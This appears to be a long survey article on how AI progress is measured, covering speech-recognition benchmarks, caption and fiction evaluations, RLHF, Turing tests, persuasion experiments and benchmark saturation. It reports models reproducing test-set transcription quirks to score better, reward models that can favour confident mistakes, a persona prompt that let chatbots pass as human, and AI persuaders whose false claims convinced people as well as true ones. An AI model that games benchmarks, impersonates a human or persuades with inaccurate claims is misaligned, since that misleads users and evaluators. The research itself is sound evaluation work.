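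The models could often recognize the words they left out. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts usually omit an opening "thank you, Mr President". Given the full clip, five of the six leading models never transcribed the phrase, and the sixth did so in 6% of cases. When the team cut the clip down to the opening, the six models transcribed it in 67% to 100% of cases.

Lebryk and colleagues also found a pattern in the encoder's vectors that distinguished clips followed by VoxPopuli audio from clips followed by other speech. Removing this pattern from Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet replaced 88% to 95% of the copied errors with the words actually spoken. The models' error rates rose when measured against the original references but fell by 25% to 40% when measured against corrected ones. This is the study's strongest evidence because it shows that the same change can improve a transcript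 while worsening its official score.

The study doesn't establish how the models learned this. About 40% of the test speakers also appear in VoxPopuli's public training set, but the leaders copied 22% of errors for those speakers and 26% for the others, so training on the test speakers doesn't seem to explain the copying. Test transcripts in a language model's training text can't be the whole explanation, because Parakeet has no pretrained language model. Lebryk and colleagues point out that most of the affected models had trained on less than 1 million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR, with 40 million hours, copied far less. Developers may also have kept the versions of their models that scored best on the public tests.

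### Private test sets

Hugging Face had already responded to this risk in May 2026, when *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* announced 11 new English test sets, about 30 hours in all, which the company keeps private. They contain scripted and spontaneous speech in American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. Hugging Face runs the tests itself and publishes only averages over groups of sets, so that developers can't tune a model to one accent or one supplier's data.

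The private sets don't count towards the default ranking, so it still rewards models that have adapted to the public tests. Users can choose to include the private results and see how each model's rank changes. Appen and DataoceanAI supplied the private sets, and both also sell training data to developers of speech recognisers. Hugging Face has asked them not to give these recordings to their clients, but a client could still benefit from similar ones.

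*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) presents Hume's alternative, which gives separate scores for recognition of accented, emotional and noisy speech instead of one overall score. Hume therefore has a second commercial interest in showing that the established benchmarks are flawed, although it has released the code for its copying tests.

### People and machines on the radio

Leaderboards rarely include a human score, but a recent study of American religious radio includes human transcripts for comparison. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues (2026) used a fast version of Whisper large v3 to transcribe about 172,000 hours of broadcasts from July 2025. To check the result, the Pew Research Center had people transcribe 599 short clips, 100 of which also received a second, independent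 human transcript.

The machine's error rate was 5.14% against the human transcripts, while the two human transcripts of the same clip differed by 2.57%. The machine's rate is twice as high, though Bestvater and colleagues call the gap modest. The real ratio may be larger, because the machine's 5.14% includes mistakes by the person it was compared with. If two transcribers are equally accurate and seldom make the same mistake, each causes about half of their disagreement, or 1.3%. Subtracting that from 5.14% leaves about 3.9%, three times the human rate.

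The gap may also be overstated. The human figure is based on an hour and a half of audio and comes with no margin of error. The scoring kept fillers such as "uh", which Whisper often leaves out, so part of the gap may reflect transcription style. Whisper large v3 was also not the best recogniser available, since it had ranked only 25th on the leaderboard in October 2025.

The model did best on prepared speech. Its error rate was 3.5% on audio drama, 3.9% on sermons and 7.6% on calls from listeners. It was 7.3% on clips with poor sound and 4.7% on the rest. Thus at least one widely used open model still hadn't matched people on ordinary broadcasts eight years after parity on Switchboard in 2017.

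### Distant microphones

A phone held to the mouth picks up mostly speech, but a smart speaker across the room also picks up echoes and noise. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, measured how much this matters. They recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then used software to simulate how the same recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms. The words and voices stay the same, so differences in the error rate come from the acoustics. Results for the 15 leading open systems were:

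| Condition | Average WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Distant, little noise | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Distant, moderate noise | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Distant, loud noise | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The systems perform nearly identically on clean speech but differ by almost 30 points in loud noise. If the speaker also walks around, the average rises by another 1 to 3 points.

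Most of the team works at Treble Technologies, which makes the simulation software. To test the software's realism, the team compared simulated and measured acoustics in one real office. The average error rate was 27.7% with simulated acoustics and 29.0% with measured acoustics, so the simulation was, if anything, slightly too easy. A greater weakness is the lack of human listeners, which means the results show how steeply machines decline but not how far they are behind people. In the loudest condition, the energy of the speech is between 0.6 and 4 times that of the noise, and people would miss some words too.

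### Several people talking

Transcribing a meeting requires a system to work out who is speaking as well as what they say. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 hours of meetings, podcasts, dinner parties and other conversations, mostly in Chinese and English, with between 2 and 14 speakers, and deliberately includes difficult material. The best of seven systems had a word error rate of 22.5% and the worst 40.0%. The best system's score excludes 15 stretches of audio for which its output was unusable, so its true performance is somewhat worse.

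He and colleagues compared sentences spoken alone with sentences from the same recording that overlapped with other voices for at least half their length. Overlap raised the rate of word recognition errors by 27 to 39 percentage points and the share of sentences credited to the wrong person by 4 to 19 points. The systems detected speech in 71% to 93% of the overlapping audio, but assigned it to the correct speaker in only 31% to 63%.

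Poor sound quality mainly led to wrong words, while similar voices led to confusion between speakers even when nobody talked at the same time. A single error rate doesn't distinguish these errors, and the distinction matters to anyone who needs to know who agreed to what.

### Subjects and exact values

Error rates also vary by subject. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tested five recognisers on 10 to 12 hours of English in each of 12 subject areas. The lowest error rate in each area ranged from 6.3% to 26.5%. It was 13.1% for medicine and 16.0% for law, both from Google's Chirp 3. The test set excluded largely unintelligible recordings, so they don't explain these error rates.

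An error in a single digit can make a transcript useless to a computer program. Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, tested this with 300 recordings of people dictating workplace messages, which contained 1,482 exact values such as phone numbers, web addresses and doses. A system passed if its transcript contained enough information to recover the value. Writing "212 555 0104" without hyphens was fine, but "500 micrograms" for "500 mg" was not. These are some of the results for the 19 systems:

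| System | WER | Values recovered | Recordings with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 8.2% | 90.9% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe | 5.9% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
| Whisper large v3 | 5.8% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |

The system with the lowest word error rate got every value right in only half of the recordings. Deepgram's word error rate was almost twice as high, but it did much better on exact values. Each recording contains about five values, so if mistakes were independent, 91.8% accuracy per value would leave about 66% of recordings with every value right, close to the 68.7% observed. Web addresses were hardest, and a typical system recovered fewer than half of them.

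Across all 19 systems, the rank correlation between word error rate and values recovered was only −0.28, where −1 would mean that a lower error rate always went with better recovery. An earlier version of the study, which covered 12 systems and counted "212" as an error if the speaker had said "two one two", found a correlation of −0.73. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how the error rate treats numbers. A language model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each value was recoverable. People agreed with it in all 200 cases they checked, although these came from the original 12 systems.

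### Invented passages

In the tests by Saini and colleagues, two small versions of Whisper had error rates of 117% and 137% in loud noise, meaning they made more errors than there were words to transcribe. On clean speech, both had error rates below 10%. Most of the extra errors were insertions, in which the models repeated phrases or made up whole sentences during stretches of noise or near silence. Allison Koenecke and colleagues had already documented this fault in Whisper in 2024.

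Older recognisers mostly erred by substituting a similar-sounding word. Whisper's decoder works like a language model that also receives sound. When the sound carries little information, the most probable continuation can be a fluent sentence unrelated to the recording, much as captioning systems added a fork to a picture of broccoli. CTC models are partly protected from this because they can output a blank for any slice of audio.

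Larger systems made far fewer errors on noisy audio, but an average error rate doesn't show how often they invent text. Invented replacements for the silenced numbers in Hume's study are a related problem that is harder to spot. A reader might notice an unexpected sentence, but not a plausible number that wasn't in the audio.

### Differences between speakers

*Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) tested a Dutch recogniser on people of different ages and backgrounds. Its error rate was 5.5% on broadcast news, but averaged 36.2% when a more varied group of speakers read aloud and 47.5% when they talked to a machine. The system recognised women better than men, and native speakers much better than non-native ones. On read speech, the error rate for native children, the worst-recognised native group, was still about 20 percentage points lower than for the best-recognised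 non-native group.

The tests by Saini and colleagues suggest that newer systems handle some accents far better. Thirteen of the 15 speakers were not native English speakers, yet the leading systems averaged a 4.4% error rate on the close-microphone recordings. But the test was easy, because the speakers read from a script and the team discarded 26% of the recordings for mispronunciations, hesitations and other faults. Mispronunciations and hesitations occur in real conversations, and may be more common among people speaking a second language.

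It is harder to tell from public scores whether the gap between groups has closed in everyday speech. The private leaderboard sets let users compare American with other English accents, but they cover only five national accents and have no separate scores for children, older people or people with speech disorders. Beaver's 2022 survey found some of the highest error rates among people with speech disorders, so a better average for healthy adults doesn't show that recognition has improved for this group.

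## Captions and prose judged by people, 2018 to 2026

Captioning systems, like speech recognisers, now mostly use a pretrained language model as the decoder. Their captions have grown from about ten words to more than a hundred, and most word-overlap metrics are poor measures of quality at that length. Stories and conversations never had a reference text to score against, so researchers increasingly relied on human judges for all three. By 2025, judges rated the best machine captions at least as highly as human ones, and in short chats they often mistook a chatbot for a person. These judgements mainly measure how fluent, pleasing or convincing a text is, and are weaker evidence that it is true.

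### Images as input to a language model

The decoder in Show and Tell learned English from captions alone, whereas a vision-language model uses a language model already trained on a huge amount of text as its decoder. The image encoder, usually a Transformer, cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors $v_j$. As in the newest speech recognisers, a small network then converts these into vectors like those the language model uses for tokens. In the simplest version, this network is a single matrix, $u_j=Wv_j$. The converted vectors go in front of a written instruction, such as "Describe this image in detail", and the language model continues from there.

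Self-attention lets each new word draw on every square of the picture and on the earlier words. It replaces the separate attention mechanism that Xu and colleagues had added to an LSTM.

Training usually has two stages, as Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *CapArena*. Developers first train the model on many captioned images, which teaches it to connect image vectors with words. They then fine-tune it on instructions paired with suitable answers. The pretrained decoder has learned strong associations between words, which can lead it to mention objects that are not in the picture.

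### Detailed captions compared in pairs

In the 2015 COCO challenge, judges found only about 27% of the best systems' captions at least as good as a human one. Ten years later, Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with 14 vision-language models and much longer captions. The photographs came from DOCCI, a collection of everyday scenes with long human-written descriptions. Annotators first scored single captions from 1 to 5, but they often disagreed because most captions covered the main content. The team therefore showed them two anonymous captions at a time and asked which was better. It told them to value precision and important details, penalise invented objects heavily and give no credit for length alone.

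By February 2025 the team had 6,522 judgements, which took 142 seconds each on average. To turn them into a ranking, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every captioner a score $s$ and chooses the scores that best fit the results:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean judges prefer each captioner half the time, and a lead of 1 means they prefer the leader 73% of the time.

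OpenAI's GPT-4o matched or slightly surpassed the human captions. Most models with openly available weights were well behind, including one with 90 billion parameters. The exception was InternVL2, which had only 26 billion parameters but an unusually large image encoder, so a bigger language model was evidently not the only way to improve captions.

The human captions left room for improvement. One that Cheng and colleagues print misspells "yacht", and much of it describes the colours of the building behind the boat. GPT-4o's caption of the same photograph mentions the deck railings and the posters in the windows. The judges were all graduate students in language processing, including the study's first four authors. Two judges given the same pair of captions agreed 78% of the time. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o's captions were as useful to a careful reader as ordinary human ones,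 but not that it detected as much in a photograph as a careful person could.

### Scoring long captions

Human comparisons are slow, so developers would like an automatic score, but CIDEr, the metric behind the 2015 ranking, does not work for long captions. For *Painting with Words*, which introduced the DeCapBench benchmark, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had experienced annotators rate 500 detailed captions. CIDEr's correlation with their ratings was only 0.05, compared with 0.34 for BLEU and 0.36 for METEOR. In the CapArena data, CIDEr's scores matched the annotators' judgements on 38% of pairs, while always choosing the longer caption matched them on 59%. The rank correlation between CIDEr's ranking of the models and the human ranking was slightly negative, at −0.28.

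CIDEr relies on many people describing a picture in similar words. But two good 150-word descriptions of the same scene can share few phrases, and there is often only one human description to compare with.

Ye and colleagues proposed a metric that compares facts instead of phrases. A language model splits the caption into the smallest statements that make sense alone, such as "the cat is grey". It then looks for each statement in a human description, and GPT-4o checks each one against the image. Suppose a caption contains 20 statements, of which 16 are correct, and 10 of these match statements in a human description that contains 25. Precision, the share of the caption that is correct, is 16/20, or 0.80. Recall, which measures completeness, adds the six correct statements missing from the human description to both the numerator and the denominator, giving (10 + 6)/(25 + 6), or 0.52. The score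 combines precision and recall into 0.63, and the full metric averages this with a second score for purely descriptive statements. The full metric had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings.

A single rating can also hide which quality a metric tracks. For *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected 32,246 judgements from 1,020 people, who rated long captions separately for detail, correctness and fluency. On one half of the test data, CIDEr's rank correlations with these ratings were −0.07, 0.07 and 0.04 respectively. BLEU's were 0.29 for detail and 0.02 for correctness on that half, and 0.32 and −0.10 on the other. BLEU thus tends to give higher scores to more detailed captions, whether or not they are correct.

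Vision-language models are better judges. GPT-4o agreed with CapArena's annotators on 63% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 68% when ties counted. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to build an automatic version of their test. Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model with 72 billion parameters, came third in that version, ahead of two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an automatic judge can miss the same things as the captioner it is judging.

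### What captions still omit and invent

CapArena's annotators found that even strong models made certain mistakes repeatedly. GPT-4o described a car stuck under a pickup truck with its front end raised, when the rear end was raised. Another model described one cat raising a paw, but there were two cats and the paw belonged to the second. Models also described slices of tomato as "artistic shields" and a clock showing about 1:07 as showing 1:53. They wrote what such pictures usually contain and missed the unusual details.

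Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, examined where in a caption the errors occur. They split human descriptions of 198 images into single facts and checked every sentence by six captioners against them. The averages below give more weight to fine details, and the contradicted shares follow from the other two columns:

| Part of caption | Supported by the human description | Contradicted by it | Neither |
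|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Contradictions peaked in the middle half, at about 47%, where captioners moved on from the main objects to small details. Near the end they often wrote sentences like "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", which are too vague to be wrong. A measure that counts only invented objects would miss these sentences.

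The human descriptions showed neither pattern, but Hu and colleagues checked each one against facts taken from that same description, so it was almost certain to pass. Some of the captioners' unmatched sentences may also correctly describe details that the human writer left out. The rise and fall within a caption is therefore better evidence than the high error rates.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured what captions leave out in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*. They gave each caption to an image generator, which drew a new picture from the words alone. A vision-language model then did standard tasks on the new picture, such as answering questions or locating objects. If the caption had left out what a task needed, the model would usually fail. The test covers captioners from the whole period, including Show and Tell. The rows for types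 of task are averages of the published scores on ten test sets:

| Task | Show and Tell | Qwen3-VL 32B | Original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 29.6 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Mathematics and diagrams | 16.5 | 29.8 | 33.4 |
| Reading text in the image | 10.5 | 40.1 | 61.4 |
| Locating objects | 19.2 | 23.7 | 36.5 |
| All ten test sets | 20.8 | 43.7 | 52.3 |

Qwen3-VL, the best captioner in the test, closed 73% of the gap between Show and Tell and the original images. Its captions preserved almost everything needed for general questions but lost much of the written text and most of the layout.

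Part of the improvement comes from length, because Show and Tell learned to write a single short sentence. The scores also depend on the other models in the chain. An image generator may garble a sign that the caption quoted correctly, or move an object to the other side of the picture. The generator, the judge and the winning captioner are all Qwen models, which might favour that captioner. Tang and colleagues have not yet compared their scores with human judgements of the captions.

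### Why the likeliest words make dull text

Captioners and translation systems had long searched for the most probable sentence. This works when the input largely determines the output, but it works badly for stories or articles. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) let GPT-2 continue passages of web text in several ways and compared the results with the human continuations:

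| Method | Perplexity of the text | Passages stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Likeliest token every time | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.1 | 0.4% |

The perplexities were calculated from GPT-2's own probabilities. People do not write the most predictable word every time, since the reader would learn nothing from a text with no surprises. A program that always picks the most likely token produces text far more predictable than human writing. It also repeats itself in loops, because once a phrase has occurred twice, the model gives it a higher probability of occurring again, and each repetition raises that probability further.

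Sampling from all tokens causes the opposite problem. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary make no sense. Each is very unlikely, but together they may account for, say, 5% of the probability. A passage of 200 tokens would then contain about ten of them, and a single one can make the rest of the text incoherent.

Nucleus sampling removes this tail. At each step the program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set $V$ whose total reaches a chosen level $p$:

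$$\sum_{w\in V}P(w\mid\text{context})\ge p$$

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the next word from the set. Suppose that after "The dog chased the" the model gives "cat" 60%, "ball" 30% and "moon" 10%. With $p$ = 0.9, the set contains only "cat" and "ball", which now have probabilities of 67% and 33%. After "The capital of France is", the set may contain a single word, and at the start of a story it may contain thousands. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely words rarer at every step, but does not remove them. Better sampling made GPT-2's text look more human without any change to the model.

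### Training on human preferences

Even with good sampling, a language model only continues text. Given a question, GPT-3 might continue with more questions, because lists of questions occur on the web. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 adapted to do what users ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, trained it in three steps:

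- About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
- The contractors ranked between four and nine machine answers to the same request. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$.
- Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to write answers with higher scores.

The reward model uses the same formula as CapArena's ranking. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, its loss is

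$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

which shrinks as the better answer's score rises above the other's. In the third step the team subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's probabilities moved far from those of the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, training can find odd answers that the reward model scores highly and people dislike.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Someone forecasting from size or loss alone would have expected the opposite. The larger GPT-3 had more knowledge, but its answers often weren't what the user wanted. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

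These results measure the preferences of a small group, and pairs of contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. The preferred model, InstructGPT, was also more accurate in some respects. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it added unsupported information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the reward model is trained only on people's judgements, so training can also reward a confident mistake that none of them noticed.

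### News articles and the Turing test

The first large test of whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing used news articles. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subheadings from a news site and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of human and machine articles and judged which were which. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately poor model, 76% for a model with 125 million parameters and 52% for GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Readers were also right 52% of the time when GPT-3's articles were about 500 words long.

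The test measured style. GPT-3 had no information about an event beyond the headline and subheading, so it had to make up the quotations and figures. A reader who checked them could have identified many of the articles as machine-written.

A conversation is harder to fake, because the judge can choose what to ask. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games with 126 students and 158 online workers. The judge chatted with both at once for up to five minutes. Some of the models had a prompt telling them to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The machines were taken for the human in these shares of games:

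| Machine | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't just guessing. But without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, despite having far more knowledge. The test therefore measures how well a machine imitates a person, and showing too much knowledge can reveal that it is a machine. Most judges made small talk, and many relied on typing errors or tone. Those who said something strange, or told the witnesses to ignore their instructions, were right most often, but few tried this.

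Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, which followed Turing's own guidelines more closely. Only one participant mistook the model for the person. The researchers consider claims that language models pass the test premature. According to Jones and Bergen, this and another three-way test used older models, which judges identified more than 90% of the time. The model, the prompt and the rules all differed, so the two results don't show how much each one matters.

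In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) repeated the test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse than models had in English, because it had presumably seen less Finnish, especially everyday spoken Finnish. They let the model write its own persona prompt, and each of its answers had to be about as long as the human's. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges identified the person correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

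This is weaker evidence than the English result. The score, correct minus incorrect judgements divided by the total, was 0.03, but with only 36 games the margin of error is about 0.33. Even judges who were right nearly twice as often as they were wrong might not have differed significantly from chance. The reasons judges gave are more informative. When they relied on language, as in 58 judgements, the score was −0.35, meaning they were wrong much more often than right. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but the model could write it too. When they probed known weaknesses of language models, the score was 0.29. People who learn what to look for may therefore do better than the averages suggest.

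### Persuasion

A machine can sound human without influencing anyone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured influence directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text chat with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. Shifts are in points compared with that group:

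| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top 10% in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The gap between them and the AI in the same round of the study narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

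The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

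Persuasiveness is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Whether people felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but people could hardly tell the difference.

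The chats also affected real decisions, but the effects mostly faded. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A chat with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a chat with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. The team contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy chats. The AI's effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

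The participants were paid to read every message from a stranger, which voters and donors usually aren't. The software also stopped human persuaders from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which added to the AI's advantage in speed. Spoken conversation would slow the AI down as well, and may favour people in other ways.

### Fiction and its readers

Studies comparing machine and human fiction disagree, and much of this is because they use different readers. Among the earlier studies listed in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), two found that ordinary readers preferred the machine's writing, even to that of canonical authors such as Shakespeare, while two found that literary experts preferred professional writers. The paper also found that one type of reader, mostly people without literary training, values readability and a varied vocabulary.

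*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested expert and general readers in one experiment. Graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw one human and one machine passage, both unlabelled, and chose the better one. The 28 expert readers came from the same writing programmes, and the 516 general readers had college degrees. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the 50 authors.

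| Share of pairs in which readers chose the AI passage | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted models | about 27% | about 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned ChatGPT | 58% | 70% |
| Faithfulness to the author's style, prompted models | about 29% | about 51% |
| Faithfulness to the author's style, fine-tuned ChatGPT | 74% | 80% |

The figures for prompted models follow from the published odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than the percentages do. For example, a 74% share corresponds to an odds ratio of about 8, which is the odds of choosing an AI passage (0.74/0.26) divided by the odds of choosing a human one (0.26/0.74).

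Fine-tuning removed clichés and other habits that experts disliked. A commercial detector classified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author. The prompted models date from 2024, so their poor results with experts are weak evidence about current models.

The general readers' preference is hard to interpret. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with one another on the quality of the prompted passages was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to varied tastes, but hurried or inattentive readers would produce the same figure. There were only 28 experts, and they had also written the human passages, though none judged their own. Judging 450-word passages also doesn't test plot or whether characters stay consistent over a whole novel.

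Comparing passages in pairs also cannot reveal how much a model's passages resemble one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research finding that reliance on generative AI makes creative writing less varied as a whole. Suppose a model gives each of 100 stories the same touching last scene. Readers may prefer each story to the human one it is paired with, because each reader sees the scene only once. Someone who read all 100 might well prefer the human collection.

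## What benchmark scores show about the rate of progress

Human judgements of captions and prose are expensive and depend on who the judges are, so most estimates of the pace of AI progress rely on benchmark scores. These scores clearly show that systems improved. The rate of improvement is much harder to determine, because it depends on the scale used, the starting date and how close the scores are to the best possible score.

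### Extending the Switchboard trend

Error rates on Switchboard telephone calls had settled at about 15% by the mid-2000s. Suppose they were still there in 2010. In 2017 Xiong and colleagues reached 5.1%. If the rate fell by the same proportion every year, each year multiplied it by

$$\left(\frac{5.1}{15}\right)^{1/7}=0.857$$

which is a fall of 14.3% a year. Nine more years at that pace would give 5.1 × 0.857⁹, or about 1.3%, in 2026.

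The projection changes a great deal with the starting point. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, list earlier results that allow the same calculation from other years:

| Starting year | Error rate | Yearly fall until 2017 | Projection for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
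| 2010 (assumed) | 15% | 14.3% | 1.3% |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% |

A more serious problem is that an error rate of 1.3% would mean very little. Careful transcribers of similar calls disagreed on just over 4% of the words. According to *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019), 95% of these disagreements were judgement calls about contractions, rapid or difficult speech, and disfluencies such as broken-off words, so only about 0.2% of the words were clear mistakes. Even a flawless listener would differ from the reference transcript on roughly 4% of words by making other reasonable choices. To reach 1.3%, a recogniser would have to reproduce the reference's arbitrary choices, as some recognisers have since learned to do on parliamentary speeches.

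Stolcke and Droppo point out that transcribers could agree more often by adopting common rules for unclear cases, without understanding more of the speech. Noise in the training transcripts matters less than noise in the test transcripts. Most of Microsoft's training data came from quick transcription, according to *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. The system's error rate was still well below the rate at which quick transcribers disagree, probably because random mistakes partly cancel out over 2,000 hours of speech. Mistakes in the test transcripts don't cancel out, since each one counts as an error for a system that heard the word correctly.

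Progress did slow down. The earlier trend implied an error rate of 2.4% for 2022, but the best published result by then was 4.3%. The same system's rate fell to 2.3%, close to the trend, when Faria and colleagues corrected the reference transcripts and changed the scoring, but new scoring would have lowered the 2017 figure too. The corrected transcripts alone took about two percentage points off the error rate of each recogniser they tested. That would lower Microsoft's 2017 rate from 5.1% to roughly 3.1%, compared with 2.7% for the later system on the same transcripts. On this rough estimate, the error rate fell by only about 3% a year after 2017, and the official scores give almost the same figure.

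### Floors, ceilings and scales

How good a benchmark score is depends on the range of realistic scores. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues call the best realistic result the ceiling and a clearly unimpressive result the floor (*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, 2022). On a test with two equally common answers, the floor is 50%, the score expected from guessing. Errors in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100%.

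On Switchboard, where lower scores are better, the best possible error rate is perhaps 4%. The avoidable error, meaning the error above that rate, fell from 11 points in 2010 to 1.1 points in 2017, or 28% a year, and the projection for 2026 becomes 4.1% instead of 1.3%. If the best possible rate is 5%, the avoidable error fell from 10 points to 0.1, or 48% a year. The yearly improvement calculated from the same two measurements is therefore 14%, 28% or 48%, depending on whether the best possible error rate is 0%, 4% or 5%.

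The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two points falls by 1.4 percentage points a year, reaches zero in 2020 and gives an impossible −7.6% in 2026. For accuracy scores, researchers often avoid this problem by using log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. Going from 50% to 59% adds nine points, as does going from 90% to 99%, but the first adds 0.36 in log-odds and the second adds 2.40, because the second removes nine out of ten remaining errors.

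### How benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, charted how quickly this happens by putting popular benchmarks on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{human score}}{\text{human score}-\text{first score}}$$

Benchmark scores can be rescaled so that the first result on a test is −1 and the human score is 0. On GLUE, the first score was 70.0 and people scored 87.1, so BERT's 80.5 becomes −0.39, which means BERT had closed 61% of the gap. Kiela and colleagues conclude that machines used to take decades to pass the human score on a benchmark but now routinely do so within a few years.

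Shorter benchmark lifetimes don't prove that progress has sped up. Models are already strong when researchers design a test today, so newer tests tend to start with a smaller gap between models and people. GLUE, for example, began with a gap of only 17 points. If models gain 5 points a year, they close a 60-point gap in 12 years but a 15-point gap in 3.

Kiela and colleagues proposed tests that change as models improve. People write examples that a current model gets wrong, other people check them, and developers train the next model on the results. Leading models scored above 90% on some ordinary tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no higher than 50% on the later rounds of ANLI, a test built this way. The scores are low partly because the method selects examples that models get wrong. The models also became harder to fool, and in the later rounds crowd workers succeeded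 in fewer than one attempt in ten. ANLI has since become a fixed test in the collections used for forecasting.

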